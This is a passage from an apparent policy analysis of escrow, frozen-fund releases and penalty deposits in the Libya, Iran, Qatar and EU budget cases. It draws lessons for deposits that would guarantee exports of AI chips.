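The United States could instead have deposited $540 million of its own money, to go to the families if Libya was still on the list at the deadline. That would have protected the families and made the American government pay for its delay. But few people would want a government to decide whether another state supports terrorism when one answer would cost it half a billion dollars. A supplier state could make the same objection about export licences for AI chips, since a deposit large enough to speed up a reluctant government might also rush a genuine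 security review.

A recipient state could copy Libya's approach more directly by putting its promised investments in escrow and taking them back if the chips came late. In the Emirati case, the American companies waiting for the investment would lose out first. The Commerce Department would lose no money, but the threat might be more effective than Libya's was, because Lutnick had reportedly wanted those investments finalized before he approved the exports.

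## The 2013 interim deal and the JCPOA: releasing Iran's frozen funds in stages

Ten years after the Lockerbie deal, negotiators again used staged payments, this time to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The payments were part of the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal that Iran made in November 2013 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It gave Iran a few billion dollars of its own oil revenue in instalments while the seven governments negotiated a permanent agreement. That agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed in July 2015 and had no payment schedule. Under it, Iran regained access to the rest of its money all at once on 16 January 2016, which the agreement called Implementation Day.

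Under both arrangements, the money was frozen rather than held in strict escrow. It still belonged to Iran, but another state's orders prevented Iran from using it, and no neutral agent had instructions to pay it out. However, the interim deal released large sums in stages, based on an inspector's reports, which is close to what an access deposit would require.

### How the oil money got stuck

Under a law Congress passed at the end of 2011, foreign banks that knowingly handled significant transactions with Iran's central bank could lose their correspondent accounts in the United States, which they use to make payments in dollars. The law exempted banks in countries that had significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil.

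A second law narrowed that exception from 6 February 2013. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, explained in *What does section 504 of the TRA do?* (2013) that a bank kept its protection only if the payment was for trade between its own country and Iran, and the money Iran earned went into an account in that country and stayed out of Iran.

If a Japanese refinery bought $100 million of Iranian crude, it would pay the money into an Iranian account at a Japanese bank. Iran could spend it on Japanese goods shipped directly to Iran, or on food, medicine and medical devices from anywhere. It could not withdraw cash, move the money to a bank in Switzerland or buy German machinery. Whoever received payment for the Japanese goods had to be Japanese and could not belong to the Iranian government. These rules come from the Treasury's answers to banks, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Questions Relating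 to the Implementation of Section 504* (2013).

Twenty jurisdictions had the exception when the change took effect, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Iran earned more from selling them oil than it could spend on their goods, so the balances grew. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Sanctions Against Iran* described the effect as "locking up" the revenue overseas.

Carter's freeze in 1979 worked because American banks held the deposits. By 2013 the United States did not need to hold the money, because foreign banks valued their dollar business more than their Iranian customer. But this meant Washington depended on other countries to keep the money locked up. Adam Szubin, then the Treasury's acting head of sanctions policy, told the Senate in August 2015 that "Iran's escrowed reserves are not in our hands" and warned that those countries might stop cooperating if the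 United States rejected the nuclear deal (*Written Testimony of Adam J. Szubin*).

### The schedule for 2014

In the interim deal, E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), the six powers promised only to let Iran bring home "an agreed amount" of its revenue. (E3+3 is a European name for these powers.) The amount was $4.2 billion over six months, and in January 2014 the parties agreed on a schedule of instalments.

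In return, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and freeze most other nuclear work, including at its unfinished reactor at Arak. It would also get rid of its gaseous uranium enriched to about 20 percent, by diluting half of it to 5 percent or less and converting the other half into an oxide unsuitable for further enrichment. The 20 percent uranium was the most worrying material because reaching that level takes roughly nine-tenths of the effort needed to make uranium for a bomb, according to *Iran Nuclear Agreement*, a briefing for Congress (Katzman and Kerr 2016).

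The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, would verify all this. The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014) reproduces a White House statement that includes the payment schedule.

| Due in 2014 | Sum | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | None |
| 1 March | $450 million | The IAEA confirms half of the promised dilution |
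| 7 March | $550 million | None |
| 10 April | $550 million | None |
| 15 April | $450 million | The IAEA confirms all of the promised dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | None |
| 17 June | $550 million | None |
| 20 July | $550 million | The IAEA confirms that Iran has fulfilled all its commitments |

The schedule also depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its promises. The six payments of $550 million therefore rewarded Iran mainly for continued restraint. They came 34 days apart, except for the last, which came a day earlier to fall on day 180, according to an American official quoted in AFP's *Iran to get first $550 mn of blocked funds in February*. The two payments of $450 million rewarded a physical task that inspectors could measure.

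### What the inspectors certified

Iran had 209.1 kilograms of the 20 percent material in gaseous form when the deal took effect on 20 January. The IAEA (2014) reported in March that Iran had diluted 74.6 kilograms. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) later confirmed that Iran had diluted 104.56 kilograms by 14 April, one day before the second dilution payment was due. This completed the half that Iran had promised to dilute. The two payments released about $8.6 million of Iran's own money for each kilogram diluted.

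The agency's monthly report came out on 17 April, two days after the due date. The State Department said the United States had taken steps to release the $450 million, according to Reuters' *U.S. to release $450M for Iran* (2014). The agency's report also showed that Iran was behind schedule on a plant it needed for another commitment, converting newly made low-enriched uranium into oxide. The delay did not stop the payment, which depended on dilution. Iran started the plant in July, the month of the final payment. By then it had also diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

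The inspectors had a fairly easy job as certifiers because they could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and did not have to decide whether Iran had given up wanting a bomb. But their reports did not oblige anyone to pay. On the day the deal took effect, American officials explained in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran and Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014) that the IAEA had reported its findings, and that the six powers and the European Union had then decided that Iran was complying. The officials added that the United States would revoke the relief if Iran failed to meet its commitments.

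Here the United States kept the final decision on payment, whereas in the Algiers escrow the certificate itself had triggered it. A joint commission of the parties was to meet at least monthly to discuss problems, but it could only refer them to more senior officials of the same governments. For an access deposit, an impartial inspector's report would be of limited use if the supplier state could still decide for itself whether it had been late.

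### Moving $550 million

A bank would have risked its correspondent accounts by sending the first payment to a third country without American permission. The Treasury gave permission, and the transfer began on 31 January. No American bank took part, but a Treasury spokesperson told reporters that the United States had helped to arrange the transfer (Fin24, 2014). Takemoto and Yamaguchi (2014) reported in *Japan makes first oil payment to Iran in a year* that the money went from an account at Japan's central bank to an account of Iran's central bank in Switzerland. They could not find out why Japan had paid before China, India or South Korea, which also held billions of dollars for Iran.

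Two months later Iran had yet to withdraw the $550 million from its Swiss bank, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by International Business Times. It had not taken much of the later payments either. Banks feared breaking the many American sanctions still in force, and the US government wrote to several of them to explain what it allowed. Western officials also partly blamed Iran. Before releasing money, the banks needed to know where it was going and what it was for, and Iranian officials were sometimes slow to tell them.

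Iranian officials gave different accounts of Iran's access to the released funds. In mid-April the negotiator Majid Takht-Ravanchi said that the central bank could readily access them, according to Reuters' *Iran expects fifth payment under deal* (2014). At the end of May Akbar Torkan, an adviser to Iran's president, told the Financial Times that Iran had withdrawn less than half, and blamed "complicated procedures" and American banking sanctions. Trend's *Iran hampered over release of frozen oil revenues, says official* (2014), which relayed the interview, noted that he also played the matter down, saying that the final agreement mattered more.

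Critics in Tehran doubted that the money had arrived. According to Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language broadcaster in the Netherlands, Abbas Araghchi, another negotiator, announced that Iran had received the fourth and fifth payments before its central bank reported receiving them. The bank said they came as $1 billion from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. The confusion was probably due in part to different ideas of what counted as payment. The United States could count a payment as made once it allowed the transfer, while Iran's central bank could count it once the money reached its account. An Iranian importer would have counted it only when a bank agreed to pay a supplier.

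The published schedule included no interest or penalty for these delays. If banks took three months to carry out a payment, Iran had to wait, while the United States kept the nuclear freeze it had bargained for. Iran could have responded by slowing its own compliance, but that would have put the next payment at risk.

### Extending the deal

The negotiators missed their July 2014 deadline for a permanent agreement and extended the interim deal to 24 November. Iran would get another $2.8 billion, which kept the payments at their original rate of $700 million a month. It also agreed to new steps, such as turning 25 kilograms of its uranium oxide enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel, which would make the material still harder to use in a bomb. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014) reproduces the American account of these terms.

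Japan's central bank sent the first $1 billion in two instalments, this time to an Iranian account in Oman. The IAEA had confirmed on 20 August that Iran was carrying out the extended deal, according to Reuters' *Iran gets $1bn under extended nuclear deal* (2014).

A second extension, to the end of June 2015, added $4.9 billion in ten payments of $490 million. Iran's central bank announced the fifth on 31 March, according to Rajabova's *Tehran gets new tranche of frozen assets*. The three phases totaled $11.9 billion. Katzman and Kerr wrote that the monthly $700 million remained available until Implementation Day. If Iran received it throughout, the interim deal released a little under $17 billion in two years.

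These extensions went better than those of the Lockerbie escrow. Iran and the United States both gained from each renewal, since Iran kept receiving money and its nuclear programme stayed frozen.

### The case for small steps

If the six powers had released the whole $4.2 billion on the first day, Iran could have restarted its 20 percent enrichment with the money already in hand. If they had held everything until day 180, Iran would have had to freeze its programme for six months and hope to be paid. With instalments, a side that was cheated would have lost only one or two payments, or a few weeks of compliance. Each step also gave both sides some evidence about whether to trust each other with the next one. This is the best argument for staging, and the first six months support it. By July, both the IAEA and the American government had found that Iran had done what it promised.

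The staged releases probably worked as well as they did because so much of Iran's money stayed out of reach. The $4.2 billion was about 4 percent of the roughly $100 billion that Iran held abroad. American officials expected Iran to lose $30 billion to oil sanctions during the same six months, far more than it received. If Iran had cheated, it would have lost the next $550 million and, more importantly, its chance of getting the rest. The United States had no comparable leverage when Iran stopped replenishing the Security Account in 1992.

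Staging can also reduce the risk for a recipient of AI access. The recipient could build one data centre at a time and start the next only when the chips for the last had arrived. But staging would not make a supplier pay anything for delivering late.

### Implementation Day

The JCPOA reversed the order of the interim deal by requiring Iran to complete a long list of tasks before it got any new relief. Iran had to cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060, reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and remove the core of the Arak reactor. Szubin told senators that there was no "signing bonus" and that he expected the work to take six to nine months. Until the work was done, Iran would get only the relief it was already getting under the interim deal.

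The United States signed the waivers of its sanctions laws on 18 October 2015, but they would take effect only once the IAEA certified that Iran had finished the required work. This was somewhat like escrow, except that the United States held the signed waivers itself instead of giving them to a third party. The IAEA certified the work on 16 January 2016, and the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted the agreed sanctions the same day. The JCPOA's later milestones concerned sanctions lists, legislation and UN resolutions rather than payments.

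Even Iranian officials disagreed about how much money this released. In July 2015 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, put the usable sum at $29 billion to $30 billion. Two days later a senior lawmaker put the total at $130 billion, according to Al-Monitor (2015). The following month Szubin estimated that Iran's central bank had $100 billion to $125 billion abroad, of which it could use a little more than $50 billion.

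Three days after Implementation Day, Seif said Iran would receive $32 billion in unfrozen assets, with $28 billion going to the central bank and the rest to the treasury, according to RFE/RL's *Central Bank Chief Says Iran To Receive $32 Billion In Unfrozen Assets*. Iran's government spokesman put the figure at $100 billion. Stephen Mull, who coordinated the agreement for the State Department, told Congress in February that Iran had gained access to about $100 billion but that more than $50 billion of it was already tied up, according to Jewish Journal's *Iran's windfall from nuclear deal cut in half by debts* (2016).

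Much of the disagreement was over which funds to count. Seif's breakdown, reported by Trend, listed $50 billion invested in oil projects, $22 billion deposited in China as collateral, and $32 billion free. The total is $104 billion, so the small and large figures could both be right. The $18 billion gap between Seif's $32 billion and the American $50 billion is harder to explain. The Chinese collateral is close to that amount, but Szubin had already excluded money committed to projects with China. The Washington Institute reported that both Seif and the US treasury secretary excluded at least $20 billion that Iran had committed to future purchases.

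Each side also had political reasons for the number it chose. American opponents of the deal could make it look more dangerous by quoting the largest total, while Seif may have wanted to discourage Iranians from expecting a windfall. An access deal could lead to a similar dispute if it promised "access" to a quantity of computing power without specifying whether that included chips the supplier's own companies had already reserved.

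### Why the banks held back

Within days, Seif announced transfers of some of the funds from Japan and South Korea to banks in Germany and the United Arab Emirates, as AP's *Iran moves assets, awaits benefits as sanctions are lifted* reported. But in April he said in Washington, "In general, we are not able to use our frozen funds abroad", according to DW's *Iran* (2016). He had earlier described the $32 billion as already in Iran's possession, so he presumably meant that Iran owned the money and could move some of it, but struggled to find banks that would make payments with it.

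The banks had good reasons to refuse. The older American embargo remained, so Iranian banks still could not clear dollars through New York. More than 225 people and companies linked to Iran stayed on the American blacklist, and a foreign bank that handled a significant payment for some of them, such as the airline Mahan Air, could lose access to the American financial system. Banks also knew that the United States punished mistakes. In 2012, Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ had paid $9 million to settle charges over payments to Iran dating back to 2007.

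Banks also had to consider how long the relief would last. Szubin had assured senators that the United States could restore its sanctions "in a matter of days" and that contracts signed in the meantime would have no protection. This was meant to deter Iran from violating the deal, but it also discouraged banks. A German bank that made a five-year loan to an Iranian factory might have to stop dealing with the borrower after a year.

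Iran demanded that the United States fulfil its commitments "not on paper but in practice", according to Reuters (2016). The White House answered that the agreement did not include access to the global financial system. The Americans had a strong case based on the text, since they had lifted the sanctions they promised to lift and had openly said which would stay. Iran's complaint was also reasonable, because it had dismantled equipment in exchange for economic benefits, and much of the benefit depended on banks that had made no commitments to Iran.

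This matters for deciding when to release an access deposit. If the deposit were released as soon as the supplier state issued an export licence, the state could have its money back long before the recipient had a working chip. In the Emirati case, about six months passed between G42's approval and confirmation that a first batch of chips had arrived. Releasing the deposit only on delivery would protect the recipient better, but the supplier government would then be responsible for delays by manufacturers and shippers.

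### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the JCPOA. OFAC said the United States would give companies time to wind down their business with Iran, then reimpose the nuclear sanctions it had lifted.

Iran kept the money it had already brought home or spent. But its oil sales, its new banking relationships and any money still abroad depended on continued American permission. Some of its oil revenue was later frozen in South Korea, including the $6 billion that the United States and Iran arranged to move to Qatar in 2023.

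American officials had presented the power to restore sanctions as a safeguard against Iranian cheating, but nothing limited it to that purpose. Although lifting the sanctions had required the IAEA's certificate, the president could reimpose them without a finding from the IAEA or anyone else.

The withdrawal showed the main weakness of both agreements, which was that only Iran's money had been at stake. The United States had posted no deposit for Iran to claim. Iran's only real security was its ability to expand uranium enrichment, and in 2019 it began to exceed the agreed limits. This put pressure on Washington, but it also exposed Iran to more sanctions and the risk of attack, and it did not replace the lost oil revenue.

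The United States arguably had more at stake than money, since Szubin had warned in 2015 that walking away would divide the countries enforcing the sanctions and weaken American leverage. But such harm is uncertain, and a president who thinks the deal is bad may not believe in it. Losing a deposit would have been harder to dismiss, though it might not have changed the decision either. Szubin put Iran's lost oil revenue since 2012 at about $160 billion, and a deposit would have covered very little of that.

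Iran's most secure benefits were those already in its possession. The same would be true for a state bargaining for AI access. If the supplier changed its mind, chips installed in the state's own data centres would keep running, at least for a while, but the supplier could cut off a model used over the internet the same day.

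## Iran's $6 billion in Qatar and the 2026 Islamabad memorandum

When the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, billions of dollars that South Korea owed for Iranian oil got stuck in South Korean banks. Five years later, the United States let $6 billion of it move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Qatar was on good terms with both governments and had no claim on the money, so it was about as neutral a holder as Iran was likely to find. But the United States stopped Iran from using the money less than a month after it reached Qatar, and an American promise in June 2026 to make it available collapsed almost as quickly.

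### The 2023 prisoner exchange

In September 2023 Iran let five imprisoned Americans leave, and the United States granted clemency to five Iranians. Iran's $6 billion went into special accounts supervised by Qatar's central bank. According to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026), Qatar was chosen because both sides trusted it as a mediator and its banks could manage sensitive accounts. South Korea was also glad that it no longer had to deal with the money.

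Iran could spend the money only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. If it wanted wheat, a bank in Qatar would pay the grain company directly, so no cash would reach Tehran. The US Treasury oversaw the payments. It had power over them because the Qatari banks needed access to dollars, which had also given it power over the Asian banks that held Iran's oil money.

On 7 October Hamas, which Iran had long supported, attacked Israel. Five days later Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary, told House Democrats that Iran would not get the money soon. American officials said Iran had not yet spent any of it. The United States could withhold the money without confiscating or moving it, because Qatar would not pay without American approval.

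Few American politicians would have defended the payments that week, even for medicine. But Iran had already released the five prisoners and could not take them back, while the United States could still withdraw its permission for the payments. The halt did not require anyone to find that Iran had broken the deal.

### Bargaining over the money during the war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April.

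The Qatar accounts came up as soon as the two sides met in Islamabad. On 11 April a senior Iranian source said that the United States had agreed to release the money, and linked the release to safe passage through the strait. An American official quickly denied any such agreement, according to Reuters' *Iranian source says US has agreed to unfreeze Iranian funds* (2026).

By late May Iran wanted much more than $6 billion. The National's *The 24bn question* (2026) reported that its chief negotiator was pressing for $12 billion in the first agreement, possibly followed by another $12 billion. Qatar denied having offered the funds. Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, called the $24 billion "a test of trust", according to CNA's *Iran says frozen funds key to progress in US talks* (2026). Iran had reason to want money early, because the United States had withdrawn from one agreement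 in 2018 and stopped payments under another in 2023.

President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on 17 June. It declared the war over and gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final deal on sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme. Two days earlier, Al Arabiya English's *US to release 12 bn in frozen assets* (2026) had quoted a version published by Mehr, an Iranian news agency, which promised Iran $24 billion during the 60 days, half of it before negotiations began. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) printed a leaked copy of the signed text, which contains neither the $24 billion figure nor the schedule for releasing it.

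### Paragraphs 11 and 13

In paragraph 11, the United States commits to making Iran's frozen or restricted funds "fully available for use" once the memorandum is implemented. The two countries will agree on the procedures for releasing the money "during the negotiations". Iran's central bank can then have it paid to anyone it chooses, and the United States will issue the necessary licences.

Under paragraph 13, negotiations on a final deal will start only after the two sides have begun to implement the five paragraphs on the end of the fighting, the American blockade, the Strait of Hormuz, waivers for Iranian oil exports, and the frozen funds. The two sides must also keep implementing those paragraphs. The negotiations will deal "exclusively" with the other paragraphs.

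Taken literally, the two paragraphs let each side say that the other had to move first. Iran could cite paragraph 13 and refuse to discuss its uranium until some money had moved. The United States could answer that, under paragraph 11, no money could move until the two sides had negotiated how to release it and Iran had done what the memorandum required.

The two sides could have got around this by settling the release procedures in separate preliminary talks, or by agreeing that issuing a licence was enough to begin implementing paragraph 11. But the memorandum did not provide for either, and neither government had much reason to accept the other's reading.

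A senior American official read the memorandum aloud to reporters, and the transcript in Axios' *READ* matches the leaked text of both paragraphs almost word for word, so the disagreement did not come from conflicting copies.

### How each government read the promise

On the day of the signing, American officials told reporters that Iran would get no money just for signing. They said Iran had asked for this but had accepted that access would depend on compliance and good behaviour. They added that some funds might become available during the negotiations if Iran took concrete steps, including on its nuclear programme (Iran International, *US says Iran won't get funds upfront under MoU*, 2026).

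The memorandum's text partly supports this. The United States promised to start lifting its blockade and to issue oil waivers "immediately upon the signing", but paragraph 11 ties the frozen funds to implementation. The negotiators evidently knew how to write a promise that took effect at once, but they did not write one for the funds.

However, paragraph 11 does not make the money depend on nuclear concessions. The memorandum left the future of Iran's uranium to the final deal, and until then required Iran only to keep its nuclear programme as it was. An American official could reasonably say that Iran had to reopen the strait before it got paid, but no clause as clearly let the United States also wait for progress on uranium.

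The American plan for spending the money matched the text even less closely. The News International's *US, Qatar weigh releasing billions in frozen cash to Iran* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said that the United States and Qatar were working on a way for Iran to use the $6 billion for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Iran's central bank would place the orders, and the arrangement might become a model for releasing more of the roughly $100 billion that Iran has abroad. Pakistan Telegraph's *Iranian President Pezeshkian says USD 6 billion frozen in Qatar*, also citing the Journal, added that most of the goods would come from the United States. The money would become available in phases over the 60 days, as the strait reopened and the talks advanced.

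On 23 June Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that Tehran alone would decide how to use its assets, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran will decide how to use unfrozen assets* (2026). Iran had the stronger argument on this point, because the memorandum promised payment to "any ultimate beneficiary" that Iran's central bank named.

| Question | Memorandum | American position | Iranian position |
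|---|---|---|---|
| When would Iran get the money? | On implementation, under procedures still to be agreed | In phases, as Iran complied | At least some of it early in the process |
| How much? | No figure | $6 billion at first | $12 billion, after asking for $24 billion |
| What could Iran buy? | Anything, from anyone its central bank chose | Humanitarian and other permitted goods, mostly American | Whatever it wanted |

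The restriction on purchases would also have been less strict in practice than it sounds, because the United States could control only what the accounts paid for. Jalal Qannas, an economist at Qatar University, told The New Arab that paying for imports from these accounts would spare Iran's own scarce foreign currency. Iran could then spend that currency on something else, including weapons.

### Announcements without a transfer

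On 22 June Vice President JD Vance said the United States had not yet unfrozen any Iranian assets. The next day Iranian state media reported that it had agreed to release $12 billion. On 29 June Pezeshkian said Iran had $12 billion in Qatar, of which $6 billion would be "released and returned to the country", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released*. This implied two instalments, though he gave no date for either. Other accounts put only $6 billion in Qatar, and it is unclear where the rest of his figure came from.

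An American official partly confirmed the news the same day, saying that Qatar planned to release the $6 billion to buy American food for Iranians (Gambrell and Boak, 2026, *U.S. official says $6 billion in frozen Iranian assets will be released*). Pezeshkian called the release a "great victory". The two men may have been describing the same transaction, but Pezeshkian presented it as the return of Iran's money, while the official described a purchase from American suppliers.

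Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman, Majed Al-Ansari, said on 30 June that none of the $6 billion had gone to Tehran and that its release depended on progress between Iran and the United States. Qatar stressed that it could only carry out what the two countries agreed.

Iran seems to have been holding to its reading of paragraph 13. Delegations from both countries had gone to Switzerland for talks soon after the signing. But at the end of June, Iran insisted that its officials were travelling to Qatar to discuss the frozen assets and other terms of the memorandum, not to meet the Americans "at any level".

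### The collapse in July

The agreement collapsed over the strait rather than the money. Iran had promised its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through, free of charge for 60 days. It took this to mean it could manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls afterwards. The United States thought the strait should be open to everyone without fees, as it had been before the war, and set up another route along the coast of Oman. Iran attacked ships that used it, and the United States responded with air strikes.

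On 7 July Trump declared the agreement "over". By the middle of the month the United States had restored its blockade and revoked the oil waivers, and Iran was firing at Arab countries that hosted American troops (Krauss, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). Iran blamed the United States for the failure, and a senior Iranian official claimed that Washington had violated the agreement within 48 hours (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*, August).

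The memorandum provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance, but did not say who would run it, when it would start or what would follow from its findings. When Iran and the United States accused each other of breaking the agreement, they had no named body to check the claims.

Abdolnaser Hemmati, the governor of Iran's central bank, said on 19 August that the United States had not unfrozen any funds under the memorandum (Румянцева, 2026, *Глава ЦБ Ирана заявил о неразблокировке средств США по соглашению*, Izvestia). The 60 days had run out two days earlier without a final deal. Iranian officials had spent June announcing that the money was on its way, so Hemmati's admission is fairly strong evidence that it never came.

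Qatar and Pakistan revived the talks in the autumn. On 3 November The Moscow Times' *США и Иран подготовили мирное соглашение со взаимными уступками* (2026) relayed a report that Iran had made concessions on its nuclear programme and the United States on the frozen funds. Six days later the television channel Al Arabiya said that the United States was ready to unfreeze $6 billion to $9 billion if the two sides reached a deal (Алешин, *Телеканал Al Arabiya сообщил о деталях возможной сделки США и Ирана*, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If the reported offer was real, Iran was again negotiating for money it had already been promised twice. Around 11 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran, according to a headline in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Media*.

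### The Treasury's plan to take Iranian assets

In early June, less than two weeks before the United States promised to release Iran's money, CBS News' *Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies* reported that the Treasury was considering using some of it to help repair the damage from Iranian attacks on Gulf states. It was unclear which assets the Treasury had in mind, and KTVU's *Treasury Department eyeing Iranian assets to help Gulf allies recover* noted that the plan might extend beyond those already frozen.

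Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, made the threat public on 11 June, writing that "funds extracted from Iranian Accounts" would pay for any damage that Iran inflicted on Gulf allies. The United States would also take from those accounts an amount equal to any tolls that ships paid Iran to use the Strait of Hormuz. According to Al-Monitor's *Bessent says Iran's frozen assets will pay for Gulf damage, Hormuz tolls* (2026), a person familiar with his thinking said the Treasury would also consider using Iranian assets to pay for past damage.

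Seizing the money had some legal basis. Since 2001 an emergency-powers statute has let the president confiscate property under American jurisdiction that belongs to a country engaged in armed hostilities with the United States. George W. Bush used it in 2003 to take about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money. Middle East Forum's *Iran’s $6 Billion Sits in Qatar*, an advocacy article, relied instead on *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court let American victims of terrorism collect from Iran's central bank. It proposed dividing the Qatar money between such victims and the Gulf states. There is also a moral case for seizure, because Iran had damaged airports and energy plants in countries that would otherwise have to pay for the repairs.

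But *Peterson* is a weaker precedent than it looks. The court upheld a statute that Congress had passed to let people who already had judgments against Iran collect from about $1.75 billion that the United States had blocked. The Gulf states had no such judgments or statute. The $6 billion was also in Qatar, and an American court could not simply order a bank there to hand it over.

The wartime statute has the same geographical limit. Al-Monitor estimated that about $2 billion of Iranian money was within American reach, and victims of terrorism had a strong claim to it. The American law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that these victims hold judgments against Iran worth tens of billions of dollars, and that American law lets them collect from its blocked assets. The firm argued that the president could not extinguish their rights. Their claims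 were an obstacle to returning the money to Iran, and would also have complicated giving it to Saudi Arabia or Bahrain.

The immunity of central bank assets under international law was another problem. The United States might have called the seizure a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. But countermeasures are supposed to be as reversible as possible, and money already spent on rebuilding an airport is hard to give back. Iraq paid for the damage to Kuwait under a Security Council order. The Treasury had no such order for Iran, and Russia or China could have vetoed one.

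*American financial power* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, says the announcement was probably meant to push Iran towards an agreement. An Iranian international-affairs expert had taken much the same view a few days before Bessent's post, in Ahmadi's *Seizure of Iranian assets for war compensation, more pressure tactic than policy* (2026). The timing fits, as the two presidents signed the memorandum six days after the post. In July, The New Arab still listed deductions for the Gulf states as a possibility, but there is no report that the Treasury took any Iranian money to pay them.

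### Why Qatar's neutrality did not help

Qatar appears to have kept its word by holding the money, not using it for itself, and waiting for Iran and the United States to agree. The war strained its neutrality, because Iran attacked Qatar along with the other Gulf monarchies and later hit a tanker carrying Qatari crude. Under Bessent's plan, Qatar might have become one of the countries with a claim to the money it held. It still did not try to take the money, which counts in its favor as a holder.

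The Qatar arrangement was weak because its instructions required Qatar to get American consent when each payment came due. In the Algiers escrow, Algeria's certificate was enough to release the money. An owner whose payments need the other government's consent depends on that government's future goodwill, wherever the bank is.

A named certifier could have removed some of this uncertainty. The memorandum already measured Iran's performance partly by comparing the number of ships using the strait with the number before the war. The two sides could have asked a shipping organization to count the ships each day, and told Qatar to make $100 million available for Iranian purchases after every day on which traffic met an agreed level and nobody attacked a ship. Sixty such days would have released the whole $6 billion, and Iran would have lost money on each day that it closed the strait. This would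 not have settled who should control the strait, and might not have saved the agreement, but it would have made it much harder for the two governments to dispute whether Iran had earned the money.

The certificate would also have to bind the United States. This is especially difficult for an access deposit if the United States is the supplier state, because it could block payment of a deposit it stood to lose. Suppose the United States placed $1 billion in a Qatari bank, to be paid to the UAE if a shipment of chips came late. An impartial certifier might find the shipment late, but the bank would still hesitate to pay if the US Treasury threatened its access to dollars.

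The United States could license the payment in advance, but that may offer little assurance because it could also revoke the licence. The Treasury revoked the oil waivers within about a month of issuing them on 22 June, although they were meant to run until 21 August.

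## European Union budget rules: deposits that could become fines

If Germany, France or another country that uses the euro borrows too much, the European Union can order it to lodge a deposit worth billions of euros, and can keep the money if the government does not correct its budget. These countries have accepted a kind of risk that the United States did not take in its deals with Iran and Libya, where it never put up money that it would lose by breaking its word.

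The EU deposit is a penalty deposit rather than an escrow, because the state pays only after it has broken the rules and no neutral third party is involved. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the states' budgets, recommends the penalty and holds the money.

The rules date from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which prepared for the euro. Governments feared that a member with large debts would push up interest rates for the others or need a rescue, so they limited annual deficits to 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) and public debt to 60 percent. Germany wanted automatic penalties, but France and others insisted that ministers keep the final say, and they largely prevailed. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 fixed the amounts and deadlines but left the decision to impose penalties to the Council, where the member governments' ministers vote.

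### The steps to a deposit

The European Union (2020) sets out the procedure in Article 126 of its Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

1. The Commission reports on a state that seems to have broken the limits. The Council then decides, "after an overall assessment", whether the state has an excessive deficit.
2. If it does, the Council recommends a correction and sets a deadline.
3. If the state takes no effective action, the Council can say so publicly and then give it formal notice to take particular measures.
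4. If the state ignores the notice, paragraph 11 lets the Council demand a deposit without interest or impose a fine, each "of an appropriate size". It can also make the state publish extra information before selling bonds, or ask the European Investment Bank to reconsider lending to it.

The Commission has to propose or recommend each of the Council's decisions. The accused state has no vote, and a qualified majority of the other members has to agree, which means at least 55 percent of those states with at least 65 percent of their combined population.

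Under the original 1997 rules, the Council of the European Union would normally have required a deposit first and turned it into a fine if the deficit was still excessive two years later. Since 2011, a state sanctioned under paragraph 11 is normally fined straight away, according to the amended text of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997). The same text allows about 16 months between the publication of figures showing an excessive deficit and the sanction, not counting any time when the state is following the Council's recommendations.

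Greece admitted in 2009 that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, and during the debt crisis that followed, the EU adopted a tougher law for euro members. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) moved the deposit to an earlier point in the process and allowed its terms to become harsher in stages.

The regulation set the deposit at 0.2 percent of the previous year's GDP, or about €6 billion for France, whose GDP is roughly €3 trillion. France could have had to lodge this sum in an interest-bearing deposit even with a deficit below 3 percent, if it had strayed from its medium-term budget target and ignored a warning. If the Council later found an excessive deficit, the deposit would have stopped earning interest, which at a market rate of 3 percent would have cost France about €180 million a year. If the Council then found that France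 had taken no effective action, the €6 billion would have become a fine. A state that had not lodged an interest-bearing deposit could still have had to lodge one without interest if the Commission found "particularly serious non-compliance", and a state with no deposit at all would have had to pay the fine directly.

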